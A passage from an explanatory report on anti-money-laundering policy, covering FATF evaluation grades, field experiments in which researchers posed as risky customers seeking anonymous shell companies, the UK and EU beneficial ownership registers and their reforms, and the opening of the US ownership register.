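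No country had yet reached "substantial" on the old outcome 4. That grade was particularly harsh on banks because it also covered lawyers, estate agents and other businesses, so it doesn't show that every bank had failed. FATF now grades financial firms and other businesses separately, and six of the seven countries have passed for financial firms, while only Singapore has passed for other businesses. But the new grade for financial firms also covers their regulators, so it isn't a clean measure of the banks either.

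Pol raised a more basic objection in 2018, that most of FATF's "outcomes" are really activities. The wording of the 11 outcomes largely supports him. Seven describe work that officials and firms do, such as understanding risks, cooperating with foreign colleagues, supervising, using intelligence, investigating and prosecuting. Outcome 8, on confiscation, concerns something a country could count. The other three are about preventing the misuse of companies, the funding of terrorists and the funding of weapons programmes. None of the 11 refers to how much money is laundered or how much crime there is. A country could get top grades on most of the list while its criminals laundered as much as before.

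In *Speech by FATF Executive Secretary, David Lewis*, from 2021, Lewis said that FATF's members agreed with the assessors that New Zealand was "nailing asset recovery". New Zealand also came top in Pol's study of national interception rates, though its data were incomplete. Both methods put New Zealand ahead, which is some evidence that the grades track real differences. But by Pol's estimate, New Zealand still left criminals with at least 96 percent of their proceeds. A good confiscation grade therefore seems to mean that a country does well compared with others, or with what assessors think feasible.

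The grades also depend on what evidence the assessors can get. Halliday, Levi and Reuter complained in 2014 that evaluation reports contained little data and, according to Findley and colleagues, called the whole system a "Potemkin Village". Their complaint was mainly about older reports, since FATF was only starting to grade results then. But better data have been slow to arrive. In 2022, FATF had only a limited sample on which to base its statement about how much criminal money countries recover.

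Countries also prepare for assessors' visits. Lewis told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (*'Everyone is doing badly', anti-money laundering czar warns*) that laundering investigations suddenly increase before an evaluation, as countries try to make up for earlier inaction or have a good story to tell. Consistent with this, nearly two-thirds of the 59 countries in FATF's sample had finished their national risk assessment within a year of the assessors' arrival. If activity drops again once the assessors leave, the grades overstate what a criminal would face in an ordinary year.

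### What the evaluations have achieved

Lewis criticised the evaluations to improve them, and he thought they were very effective at getting governments to act. Average compliance with the Recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in the 2022 overview. For customer due diligence and record keeping, the pass rate rose between the two rounds from 50 to 97 percent among FATF's members and from 26 to 84 percent among other countries. By 2022, FATF had publicly named more than 80 jurisdictions, and more than 60 of them had made the changes it asked for and left the process. Findley and colleagues doubt that the rules work well in practice, but they credit FATF with disproving the common 1990s fear that countries would race to loosen their rules to attract mobile capital.

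The threat of listing works because, according to Lewis, being on a list raises the cost of doing business and deters foreign investment. He also said the threat gives governments the wrong motive, since they act to avoid a bad report and rarely to reduce the harm done by crime. That would explain why laws improved faster than results, since a parliament can pass a law before the next deadline, while training investigators and winning cases takes years.

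The grades also let governments, banks and researchers compare countries on the same questions. Even a rough comparison can help a bank decide how closely to check a customer from abroad, or a government identify where its own system is weakest. The lists are less useful for comparison. Lewis admitted that they follow the evaluation schedule, which takes ten years to cover all of FATF's members, and so do not show all the places where the risk is greatest at any given time. RUSI's *It's Time to Reform and Refocus the Financial Action Task Force* proposes targeted reviews of the countries that matter most to the financial system, much as regulators began to examine the largest banks more strictly after the 2008 financial crisis.

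## Experiments on buying an anonymous company

FATF's assessors read laws and interview officials and firms to find out how well company service providers check their clients. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, instead wrote to the providers, posing as customers who wanted a company, and asked what identification they would have to send. The providers did not know about the study, so their answers are unusually good evidence on the first gate, where someone like Keller forms her company.

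The idea grew out of a smaller test in 2009, when Sharman approached 54 firms that advertised shell companies and bank accounts, as he recounts in Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016). He found it much easier to get a company without proving his identity in the United States and other rich countries than in tax havens. A journalist for the American broadcaster NPR repeated the exercise in 2012 with one firm in Belize, which followed the identification rule, and one in Delaware, which did not. Sharman's 54 firms were too few to compare countries or to show what makes a firm careful.

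### How the experiment worked

Many countries let anyone form and sell companies, so nobody has a complete list of providers. The researchers made their own by searching the web for phrases such as "company formation" for every country. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, is the project's first full report and reports 3,773 providers. Of these, 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other members of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in other developing countries.

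The researchers then invented 21 consultants. Eight came from small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Sweden and New Zealand. Eight more came from countries with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan and Guinea, and said they advised on government procurement. Four were citizens of places associated with terrorism who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination that international guidelines treat as a warning sign. One was American. All wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their business confidential, which are common reasons for forming a company. Each email asked what the company would cost and, in nearly every version, which identity documents the provider required.

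The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the groups of firms were alike on average and the researchers could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. Some emails from low-risk consultants included an extra sentence, such as a statement that FATF requires identification, a warning of legal penalties, or an offer to pay a premium for confidentiality. Some American firms read that the IRS enforced the disclosure rules. Sharman (2014) admits in *Global Shell Games*, a blog post on the project, that this claim was false. The low-risk email without an extra sentence served as the placebo.

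Most providers got two emails at least three months apart. The researchers sent a reminder if a firm did not answer within about a week, and asked again if its answer skipped the question about documents. Two people coded every reply separately, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. A reply counted as compliant if the firm asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government photo ID, partially compliant if it asked for identification without certification, and non-compliant if it offered a company without requiring any identity document. The other two outcomes were a refusal and no reply. One provider in St Kitts wanted certified copies of a passport and two utility bills, plus two references. An American firm wrote, "All that you need to do is to provide the name you want".

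The researchers bought nothing. They thanked each provider and said their needs had been met. Baradaran, Findley and colleagues (2014), in *Funding Terror*, say that the team registered its design in March 2011, the month fieldwork began. Registration makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking result. The team had planned to sort replies only into compliant and non-compliant. It later used finer categories, but a reader can combine these into the original two.

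### The replies

Findley and colleagues report results for 7,146 emails. The table splits them into a sample of 1,722 American firms and an international sample, which covers the rest and includes another 63 American firms.

| Outcome | All emails | US sample | International sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 2,336 | 2,029 |
| Refusal | 747 | 324 | 423 |
| Asked for identification, certified or not | 1,418 | 62 | 1,356 |
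| Offered a company without identification | 616 | 274 | 342 |
| Total | 7,146 | 2,996 | 4,150 |
| Offers without identification, share of emails | 8.6% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Offers without identification, share of replies | 22% | 42% | 16% |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts and differ slightly from the published ones. The paper gives 8.7 percent for offers without identification and 60.5 percent for non-replies, where the counts give 8.6 and 61.1, and no single total would produce both published figures. The first report has 7,466 emails, while the project's 2014 book, *Global Shell Games*, also by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, has 7,456. Part of the gap appears in the first report's American results, where the totals include 25 emails not counted under any of the five outcomes. The book rounds the main finding to half of all replies failing to demand certified photo ID,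 and half of those demanding no photo ID at all. None of these differences is big enough to affect a conclusion.

Of the 2,781 replies, about a quarter asked for certified identification, another quarter asked for uncertified identification, slightly more than a quarter refused the business, and 22 percent offered a company without asking for any identification. About half the replies therefore fell short of the standard, because they asked for uncertified identification or none. Most of the other half were refusals rather than requests for certified identification.

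The 22 percent also depends on where the researchers sent their emails. American firms received 42 percent of the emails because the web searches found so many American providers. These firms rarely answered, but 274 of their 660 replies (also 42 percent) offered a company with no identification, and only 10 asked for notarised documents. In the international sample, 16 percent of replies offered a company with no identification. A world average would fall between 16 and 42 percent, depending on the weight given to the United States, and nobody knows what share of the world's shell companies American providers sell.

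American law firms replied to about 17 percent of the emails. Specialised incorporation services replied to about 56 percent and were especially unlikely to ask for identification. Among places that received at least 25 emails, only Kenya was an easier source of an anonymous company. Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the worst states, and providers there are also the most likely to sell to foreigners.

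### Tax havens and rich countries

Providers in tax havens were the strictest about identification. In the international sample, about 4 percent of emails to them produced an offer without identification, compared with 8 percent in developing countries and 13 percent in rich ones. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed the placebo emails together with those that mentioned law, penalties or norms. They found that firms in tax havens asked for certified documents in 36.5 percent of cases, nearly three times the rate in OECD countries and nearly four times the rate in developing ones.

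Firms in developing countries were less likely than those in OECD countries to sell a company with no questions asked, but they were also less likely to ask for certified papers. Among firms that replied, 56 percent in developing countries and 51 percent in OECD countries did not fully comply. Firms in tax havens complied much more often than either group.

Allred and colleagues attribute this to the pressure on havens, which are small, depend heavily on incorporation business, and would be badly hurt by a place on a FATF blacklist. Rich countries wrote the rules and face less pressure to follow them. Findley and colleagues add that several countries that regulate their providers had near-perfect records. They also argue that cost can't be the obstacle, since poorer countries do at least as well as rich ones. Sharman found almost no correspondence between FATF's ratings of countries and how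 their providers behaved.

Firms in eight countries, including Jersey, the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, never offered a company without identification, but these perfect records deserve some caution because a country needed only 25 emails to be listed. If one in ten of a country's firms were willing to skip identification, 25 emails would still draw no such offers about 7 percent of the time. The comparison between whole groups of countries is much more reliable because it rests on hundreds of emails per group.

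A compliant reply also doesn't show that the provider would learn who is behind the company. The researchers recorded whether the firm asked for the customer's identity document, and a nominee can supply a genuine one. Findley and colleagues open their book with Lu Zhang, a Burger King cook in Auckland who signed company papers for $15 each. On paper she was the sole director of a company that hired a plane on which Thai forces found 35 tons of North Korean weapons in 2009. Investigators identified her easily, but she had no idea what the company did, and they never found the people behind it. If a provider in Jersey asks for a certified passport, Keller has to find somebody like Lu Zhang, and the experiment didn't measure how hard that is.

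### What changed the answers

Under the risk-based approach, firms should have asked the suspicious consultants more questions than the Swedish one. The table gives the results for the international sample as percentages of emails. It omits the firms that asked for uncertified identification, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Email | Sent | No reply | Refusal | Certified ID | No ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
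| Placebo | 1,118 | 44.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| Mentions FATF's rule | 391 | 48.6 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 9.0 |
| Mentions penalties | 383 | 49.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 7.6 |
| Offers a premium | 381 | 49.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 8.9 |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 5.4 |

A consultant on government procurement from Uzbekistan was as likely to be offered an anonymous company as a consultant from Sweden. Findley and colleagues were also worried that fewer firms asked the Uzbek consultant for certified documents, but most of that drop comes from firms that did not reply. Among firms that did, 34 percent asked the placebo customer for certified documents and 33 percent asked the customer who posed a corruption risk. Findley and colleagues suspect that careful firms drop out when a customer looks corrupt while careless ones carry on, which fits the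 figures. But no control has failed when a careful firm ignores a customer it would otherwise have asked for a passport, so the problem is that the careless firms were not put off.

The terrorism profile deterred some providers. Offers without identification fell from 8.7 to 5.4 percent in the international sample and from 11.1 to 5.7 percent in the American one. Providers still made 55 such offers to consultants whose emails were designed to look like terrorist financing. One provider offered to keep the company anonymous for an extra $25.

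Telling firms about FATF's rule in the email did not change their behavior, even though most of them probably hadn't known about it. Allred and colleagues report that in a survey after the experiment, about 70 percent of firms were not aware of the global standards.

Warnings of penalties did little better, and did not significantly change the rate of offers without identification. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013), in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, found that firms warned of penalties were less likely to reply and less likely to comply. Only mentioning the IRS, the American tax authority, had a clear effect. It reduced offers without identification from American firms from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. Much of this drop came from firms not replying, as non-replies rose from 73 to 80 percent and refusals fell. This suggests that firms respond to an enforcer they believe in,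 even if it lacks the powers the email claimed it had.

The effect of offering a premium is harder to interpret. FATF's guidance warns providers about customers who will pay extra to avoid identification. The offer lowered the share of firms asking for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, a statistically significant drop, and Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of providers can be bribed. But offers without identification fell to 6.0 percent, a change that could be chance, while silence and refusals both rose. If bribery worked on many firms, more of them should have offered a company without identification, so the evidence that paying more gets a customer anonymity is weak.

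Some of the smaller effects are also unstable. Posing as an American had no significant effect on compliance in the 2013 article and lowered it in the book. With a dozen versions of the email and five possible outcomes, a few differences will look significant by chance. When Allred and colleagues corrected for this, many of their results were no longer significant. Those that remained significant included two from tax havens. Mentioning penalties there cut requests for certified documents from 40 to 24 percent, and appealing to people to do the right thing raised refusals from 6 to 14 percent. The main pattern is more secure. In *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015) found that only the terrorism profile and the mention of the IRS reduced offers of anonymous companies.

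### How many requests it takes

An 8.6 percent success rate can be enough for Keller, because she needs only one company and can write to as many firms as she likes. Findley and colleagues measure this with a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer would have to approach before one offers a company without asking for identification. A low count means that anonymous companies are easy to get. If p is the chance that a single request succeeds, the count is 1/p, which is 20 at p = 0.05 and 10 at p = 0.10.

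The count is an average, so it doesn't say how likely Keller is to have succeeded by a given point. For that, start with failure. One request fails with probability 1 − p, and n requests all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 0.10, ten requests give a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). About a third of customers would still have nothing after ten requests, even though ten is the average number needed. A 90 percent chance takes 22 requests.

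| Requests to | p | Average needed (1/p) | Chance of success after 10 | Requests for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 4.0% | 25.2 | 33% | 57 |
| Developing countries | 8.3% | 12 | 58% | 27 |
| Rich countries | 12.8% | 7.8 | 75% | 17 |
| International sample, terrorism risk | 5.4% | 18.5 | 43% | 42 |

Tax havens are more than three times as hard as rich countries by this measure, yet 57 emails is an afternoon's work.

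The formula assumes that each firm's answer is independent of the others, which is not quite true. Some wholesalers form tens of thousands of companies through dozens of associated retailers, which may all follow the same policy. If a customer asked ten retailers that did, the chance of success would stay near 10 percent. The formula also assumes that failed attempts carry no risk. A few providers threatened to report the emails to the police, and if they did so regularly, each additional request would add to the risk. However, a customer who knows which firms are careless needs fewer attempts than one who picks at random.

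The result also depends on what counts as success. Allred and colleagues say a criminal could get an untraceable company within four attempts on average, but they count firms that asked for uncertified identification as successes, which brings p to about 25 percent. Such a firm would still have a scan of somebody's passport on file. The scan might be forged, but the company is still less anonymous than one with no identification on file, so the higher numbers of attempts, which exclude these firms, are a fairer guide.

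### Offers, purchases and silence

A provider that offers by email to form a company without documents might still ask for them when the customer tries to pay. The best evidence against this is an earlier audit by Sharman, who followed 45 firms to the final step and formed three companies in his own name, in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. None of the 45 changed its answer, so the true share of firms that change their minds is probably below about 6 percent. Providers also told the researchers in interviews that mixed messages about documents are bad for business. But Sharman was a genuine customer using his real name, and someone with a false one might have more trouble when paying.

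The larger uncertainty is how to interpret the 61 percent of emails that got no reply. If most of the silent firms had judged the customer too risky, the controls would work much better than the replies suggest. To test this, Findley and colleagues emailed firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers, with no mention of tax or confidentiality. Ninety-one percent of the international firms and 92 percent of the American ones didn't answer that email either. Most of them apparently ignore emails from strangers regardless of the request.

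Some firms that don't reply are quietly refusing. In the international sample, 45 percent of firms ignored the placebo and 58 percent ignored the terrorism profile. Since the researchers assigned the emails at random, roughly 13 firms in every 100 must have been willing to answer a Swede but not someone who looked like a terrorist financier. Keller gets no company whatever the reason for a firm's silence, so the 8.6 percent describes her chances per email. The 22 percent of replies is a better measure of whether firms that do business with strangers follow the rules, though it is somewhat too harsh because it leaves out quiet refusals.

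The sample, by contrast, probably understates how often providers break the rules. The researchers found providers through the web and public sources, and Allred and colleagues suspect that firms that avoid attention are more willing to break the rules. The researchers also wrote only in English and by email, so the results may not hold for customers who phone or visit.

### The repeat in 2020 and 2021

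The researchers ran the experiment again ten years later, with slightly over 5,400 emails. Findley and colleagues published preliminary results in January 2022.

| Outcome, share of emails | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification | 8.7% | 10% |

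Offers without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the average number of requests needed to get one fell from about 11 to 10. Demands for certified documents dropped by almost half. But more firms also refused, so firms seem to have moved away from checking customers, some by turning them down and others by not asking, rather than simply becoming laxer.

The two samples are not strictly comparable. The second search was more thorough and found over 6,000 providers, many of which the researchers set aside for a separate experiment on opening bank accounts. The wider search may have brought in more firms that serve only local customers and never answer foreigners, which would raise the percentage of firms that didn't reply and lower all the others. Between the two experiments, some firms had closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the law firm whose leaked files became the Panama Papers,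 and new ones had opened. The researchers also sent each provider at least three emails instead of two. They say they can't tell how much these differences contributed to the change in results, and that the change may be too small to mean much.

The second round's figures are also rougher. The five percentages add up to 101.1, which is more than rounding can explain. The figures are good enough to rule out a large improvement, which would have required offers without identification to fall well below 8.7 percent, but not to establish a decline.

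The coding may also have missed the main reform of the decade, the public registers in which Britain and the European Union required companies to declare their beneficial owners. The registers did not require documentary proof, and the researchers recorded only whether the provider asked for documents. A customer could buy a company without showing a passport and still have to enter an owner's name in a register, truthfully or not.

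## Company-ownership registers in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The experiments tested whether providers would ask customers to identify themselves. Ownership registers separately require companies to tell the state who owns them. In 2016 the United Kingdom became the first G20 country to open a central public register. Anyone can download all of it for free, so researchers have been able to count its errors.

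### Whom a company must name

British law calls beneficial owners "people with significant control". The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019) lists five conditions, any one of which is enough. The first four are holding more than 25 percent of the shares, holding more than 25 percent of the votes, being able to appoint or remove most of the board, and having significant influence or control in some other way. The fifth is controlling a trust or firm that would itself meet one of the other four.

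Britain's threshold is "more than" 25 percent, so four friends who hold exactly 25 percent each do not cross it. Keller would therefore need only four friends in Britain, compared with five in the earlier example. As before, only the control test would cover her.

A company has to find its owners itself, record them within 14 days, send the details to the registrar, Companies House, within another 14, and confirm them once a year. The public can see each owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and contact address, and which conditions qualify them as an owner. A company may name another company instead of a person only if that other company keeps its own ownership register or has shares on certain stock exchanges. A company can also declare that nobody qualifies, which is legal if, for example, five unconnected shareholders hold 20 percent each.

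### Why nobody checked

Until 2024 Companies House had to accept in good faith whatever companies filed. The campaign group Global Witness pointed out in *The Companies We Keep* (2018) that company service providers had to check their customers' identities, but Companies House, which formed 40 percent of new companies itself, did not. Keller could have avoided every provider in the last section by applying directly to Companies House.

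Companies House also had only six staff at first to police about 4 million entries. By January 2018 it had 20, while the ministry that pays benefits had 3,765 people investigating fraud and error. To expose the lack of checks, a businessman named Kevin Brewer formed companies with British politicians as directors and shareholders, without their knowledge. In March 2018 he became the first person prosecuted for a false company filing, and the court fined him £12,000.

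### Counting the errors

Global Witness and volunteer data scientists from the charity DataKind UK combined a copy of the register from 1 March 2018 with other data, such as lists of politicians and company officers, and ran scripts to find mistakes and suspicious entries. About 3.6 million companies, or 87 percent, had named at least one owner. Global Witness repeated the analysis the next year in *Getting the UK's House in Order*.

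| Companies that | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| declared that they had no beneficial owner | 335,010 | 336,224 |
| named a foreign company that probably did not qualify | 10,150 | 8,872 |
| had an owner who controlled over 100 companies | over 9,000 | 6,711 |
| belonged to a circle of companies that owned each other | 328 | 487 |

Most of the declarations of no owner may be true, but a false one looks the same, and Companies House did not ask for evidence. Global Witness looked for clusters of these declarations at addresses shared by more than 100 companies. On average, only 3 percent of the companies at such addresses declared no owner, compared with about 8 percent across the whole register, so a crowded address is not suspicious in itself. But at a business centre in Leeds, 95 percent of the 1,157 companies declared no owner. A man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion was a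 director of 761 of them.

Some false declarations were mistakes. Jeremy Hunt, then a cabinet minister, and his wife each held over 25 percent of a property company that had declared no such owner. He blamed an error by his accountant and apologised. A more worrying case involved PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest lender, which alleged in a London lawsuit that its former owners had moved about $1.7 billion to three British companies. In 2017 all three companies declared that they believed they had no beneficial owner. Early the next year, two of them named one, a man with an address in the Ukrainian city where the bank has its headquarters. The former owners deny the allegations.

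A few ownership entries are circular. If company A names B as its owner and B names A, neither entry identifies a person. British law forbids companies to hold each other's shares in this way, so every such entry is false, either by mistake or deliberately.

People who own hundreds of companies might be nominees, but there are innocent explanations. The largest owner in the 2018 study, with 1,193 companies, was a businessman who registered trade marks in bulk. The next, with 997, ran a firm that forms companies and keeps unused ones to sell. Earlier that year, Global Witness had reported in a preliminary analysis that five people controlled more than 6,000 companies. The full study contradicts this, because five people with at most 1,193 companies each would have had fewer than 6,000. The register had no unique number for each person, so the earlier count may have merged people with similar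 details. Open Ownership's later analysis, *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, found one person with 1,296 entities.

Some entries in the UK register are absurd. Open Government Partnership's *What Does the UK Beneficial Ownership Data Show Us?* reported 2,160 owners born in 2016 and some who gave their year of birth as 9988. By January 2018, about 4,000 owners were under the age of two, and one had not been born yet. Many had probably typed the current year by accident, since the register opened in 2016. Companies House later added age prompts to its form. Tax Justice Network's *Uncovering hidden power in the UK's PSC register* (2025) describes an entity with 41 owners, each listed as holding between 25 and 50 percent of the votes, for a total of at least 1,025 percent.

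These entries are embarrassing, but a computer can easily catch them, and we can learn little about money laundering from them. A careful criminal would have entered a plausible adult, which none of these studies could detect. The studies' counts are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many entries are false.

### The official figures

The government's official compliance rate counts a company as compliant if it filed something, whether or not it was true. In July 2017, the first point at which every company should have filed, 226,445 companies had no current ownership information on the register. By January 2019 that number had fallen to 25,133, and the compliance rate was above 99 percent.

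The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy also commissioned a survey of 500 companies about how many controlling owners each had. For a third of those that answered, the number differed from the register, typically by one person. Some of these differences may be due to respondents' mistakes or recent changes of ownership. But the survey compared only the number of owners, so a company with one real owner would have counted as a match even if the register listed a false name instead.

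In early 2018 Companies House wrote to more than 3,000 companies that had named another company as their owner. Over 70 percent then changed their records, and only 5 percent confirmed that the entry was right. Companies House had picked these companies because they looked doubtful, so their error rate can't be applied to the rest of the register. Still, the response shows that a letter can be enough to get a wrong entry changed.

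By March 2019, courts had convicted 65 directors and 77 companies of failing to report owners, with typical fines of £300 to £500. Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025) found no prosecutions in 2022 and around 50,000 companies unlawfully naming a foreign company as their owner. That is about five times Global Witness's figure, but part of the difference may come from Global Witness's narrower count. It included only foreign companies from countries without an eligible stock exchange, though many companies from other countries also have no listed shares.

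### New powers from 2024

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act of October 2023 made Companies House responsible for checking what it publishes. Its new powers took effect in March 2024. In the first year it removed false or misleading entries at 100,400 companies and rejected more than 10,200 suspicious-looking applications, according to Companies House's *Then and now* (2025). In the year to March 2026 it used its powers on about 158,000 companies, according to its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026).

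Much of this work concerned addresses. Criminals often register companies at the home or office of a stranger, who then receives letters from debt collectors. When Companies House removes a misused address, it substitutes its own, and it strikes the company off if the company does not provide a proper one. By the end of March 2026, it had removed 151,000 registered office addresses and redacted 77,900 company formation documents that contained somebody's personal details without their consent.

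Far fewer cases led to further action. Over the year, 920 companies entered a faster procedure for striking off companies registered on a false basis. Companies House sent the Insolvency Service, which prosecutes company offences, intelligence or referrals on 231 cases. These led to 19 investigations, and courts wound up five of the companies. A single case can involve thousands of companies, though. The High Court closed three linked firms that had helped overseas clients, mainly in China, to register more than 11,000 British companies without any AML checks.

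The new powers did not immediately stop determined abusers. In 2025 Tax Policy Associates described a man who had repeatedly registered fake banks under the names of real ones and started again whenever he was caught.

### Identity checks

Since 18 November 2025, nobody can form a British company until its directors have verified their identities. New owners have 14 days to do the same. Existing directors had to verify by the date of their company's next annual statement, which spread the deadlines over a year. Owners who were not directors had a deadline in their birth month, according to Gowling WLG's *Understanding ECCTA compulsory identity verification for PSCs*.

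People can verify their identity through the government's online service or an authorised company service provider. Each person gets a personal code to use for every company in which they have a role. By November 2026, people had verified more than 12 million appointments, and checks had led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026).

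Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, gives more exact figures for 11 November. By then 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual statement, and another 11.4 percent were on a path to compliance or enforcement. Even if the register were no larger than in 2019, the 11.9 percent that hadn't met the requirements would be almost half a million companies. The figures also seem to cover mainly directors, because companies use the annual statement to confirm that their directors have passed the identity check. They reveal little about owners who aren't directors, and a hidden owner is more likely to be in that group.

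The checks may have persuaded some people to close their companies. From 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026, Companies House received 139,000 applications to strike off a company, about 27,000 more than in the same period a year earlier. Some of the applicants may have been criminals, but anyone with an unused company also had a reason to close it.

The Insolvency Service won its first convictions over identity verification in September 2026. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports fines of £80, £166 and £307 for three directors, plus costs. One had verified about nine months late, shortly before the court hearing. Fines this small may prompt a forgetful landlord to verify, but they would hardly matter to Keller, who has $2 million to hide.

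### A verified nominee

An identity check proves that a name belongs to a real person. It should stop infants from being listed as owners, prevent stunts like Brewer's, and make stolen identities much harder to use. It does not test whether the person owns the company, so Keller's friends and Lu Zhang, the Auckland cook, would all pass.

Still, the check makes nominees somewhat riskier to use. Police have a real person to question, and a false filing can carry up to two years in prison. The personal code also gives officials the unique identifier that the 2018 researchers lacked, so someone who fronts for hundreds of companies should now appear as one person. This makes things harder for professional nominees and anyone who reuses the same few friends, but has little effect on someone who needs one company and has one willing friend.

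Verification also depends partly on the kind of firm that the last section showed performing badly. Providers had verified 783,000 people by the end of March 2026, roughly a fifth of the total. They must have a British AML supervisor. The official list showed 74 suspended providers and 56 that had lost their authorisation. Companies House counts complicit providers and front directors among the common forms of abuse.

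A truthful entry can also mislead. Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* points out that the register records who controls a company, who may not be the person who gets the money. Its example is Lemixton Solutions, which journalists investigated over millions of dollars of Uzbek state contracts that seemed to be missing from its accounts. On paper it was a one-person business with £100 of capital, with a 71-year-old woman in Kent as its director, shareholder and registered owner.

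### Foreign companies that own British property

Keller wants to buy property and could do so through a foreign company. Since August 2022, foreign companies that own UK property have had to declare their owners on a separate register. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) compared this register with records of properties owned by foreign companies. They found no matching entry for 15,000 properties, or 10 percent. They attributed some of these gaps to poor data but estimated that the owners of 9,000 to 13,000 properties had broken the law by not registering. Separately, 10 percent of the companies had registered without naming any beneficial owner.

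This register has a stronger penalty than the main one. A company that doesn't register can't easily sell or lease its property, or borrow against it. Companies House also issued 445 penalty notices for failure to register by March 2026, worth £23 million, an average of about £52,000 each. It reversed, waived or wrote off 144 of them, and unpaid penalties remain a problem. Even so, being able to restrict a company's property gives the government much more leverage than it has over a company with £100 of capital.

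### The European Union closes its registers to the public

In 2018 an EU directive required all member states to let anyone look up the owners of companies. The directive's stated reasons were that the press and campaign groups would scrutinise the entries and that exposure would deter criminals. Countries could make exceptions for owners at risk of harm such as kidnapping or blackmail.

Luxembourg opened its register under a 2019 law. The owner of a real estate company, whom the court papers call WM, asked the registrar to hide his or her details, and the registrar refused. Another company, Sovim, brought a similar case. The Luxembourg court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the directive was valid. One of the Court's advisers said in January 2022 that it was, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice Advocate General validates EU law on public access*, but the judges disagreed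 that November.

In *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that public access to ownership registers helps fight money laundering, and that this aim can justify even a serious intrusion into private life. But public access meant that an unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances, and could keep and spread the information. Under the earlier rules, the authorities, certain firms and anyone with a "legitimate interest" could see the data. The Court held that opening the registers to everybody was much more intrusive, and that the extra benefit was too small to justify it. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the Court replied that this was no reason to give everyone access.

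Several countries suspended access to their registers after the ruling, including Ireland, as William Fry's *CJEU judgment protects the privacy of beneficial owners* reports. Member states have since gone back to requiring outsiders to show a legitimate interest. The EU adopted new rules in 2024, most of which are due to apply from July 2027. They presume that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering have such an interest, and they let registrars inspect companies' premises. They also set the ownership threshold at "25 percent or more", so four friends with equal shares would all have to register, but five would not.

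### Open data and privacy

Police and banks can also use a closed register, so the case for an open one depends on what other users add. In Britain, DataKind's volunteers passed on the results of a first two-day event in November 2016, and Companies House then improved its form and looked into 2,500 companies with links to secretive jurisdictions. Those companies were probably most of the ones that received its letters in 2018. If so, outsiders prompted around 2,000 corrections that the registrar had not sought on its own. *Public Beneficial Ownership*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that journalists in the OpenLux investigation used Luxembourg's open register to uncover hidden companies connected with the Italian mafia.

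Many people look at the British register, though fewer than its supporters have suggested. Global Witness reported half a million searches for owners a day in April 2018. The government's review, using Companies House data, put the average at 483,537 page views a month. Most British police forces and agencies in the review said the register made investigations quicker but had not given them information they couldn't get before. Banks were divided, and some trusted other databases more. The review found no evidence either way on whether the register deterred crime, although registrations of Scottish limited partnerships fell sharply after they had to name their owners.

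Publishing company owners' details can harm people who have done nothing wrong. By the end of 2018, 447 people had asked Companies House to hide all their details from the public. It had accepted 72 requests and refused 162, and most of the others were awaiting a decision. Applicants had to show a serious risk of violence or intimidation because of the company's activities, so someone whose stalker had no connection to the business did not qualify. Since 2025, people have been able to hide their signature, occupation and, in most cases, home address.

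Much of this conflict is about personal details that researchers hardly need. They can find companies that own one another in a circle using only company numbers, and they can spot a nominee using a code for each person, which need not reveal a birthday or an address. However, they do need the whole register at once. A journalist who has to request one company at a time can check a suspicion she already has, but she can't discover that 95 percent of the companies at one address in Leeds claim to have no owner. The registrar could run that search itself. Companies House had the same data as Global Witness, but it didn't start until Global Witness had shown it how, using free software and a handful of volunteers.

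## The rise and withdrawal of the US ownership register

The United States also built an ownership register. The Corporate Transparency Act of January 2021 required FinCEN to collect the names of companies' beneficial owners in a database that the public could not search. FinCEN opened it on 1 January 2024. Less than fifteen months later, it exempted over 99 percent of the companies that were supposed to report.

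### What Congress passed

The act covers corporations, limited liability companies (LLCs) and similar entities created by filing a document with a state, as well as foreign companies that register to do business in a state. An LLC protects its owners, called members, from the company's debts, and either the members or hired managers run it.

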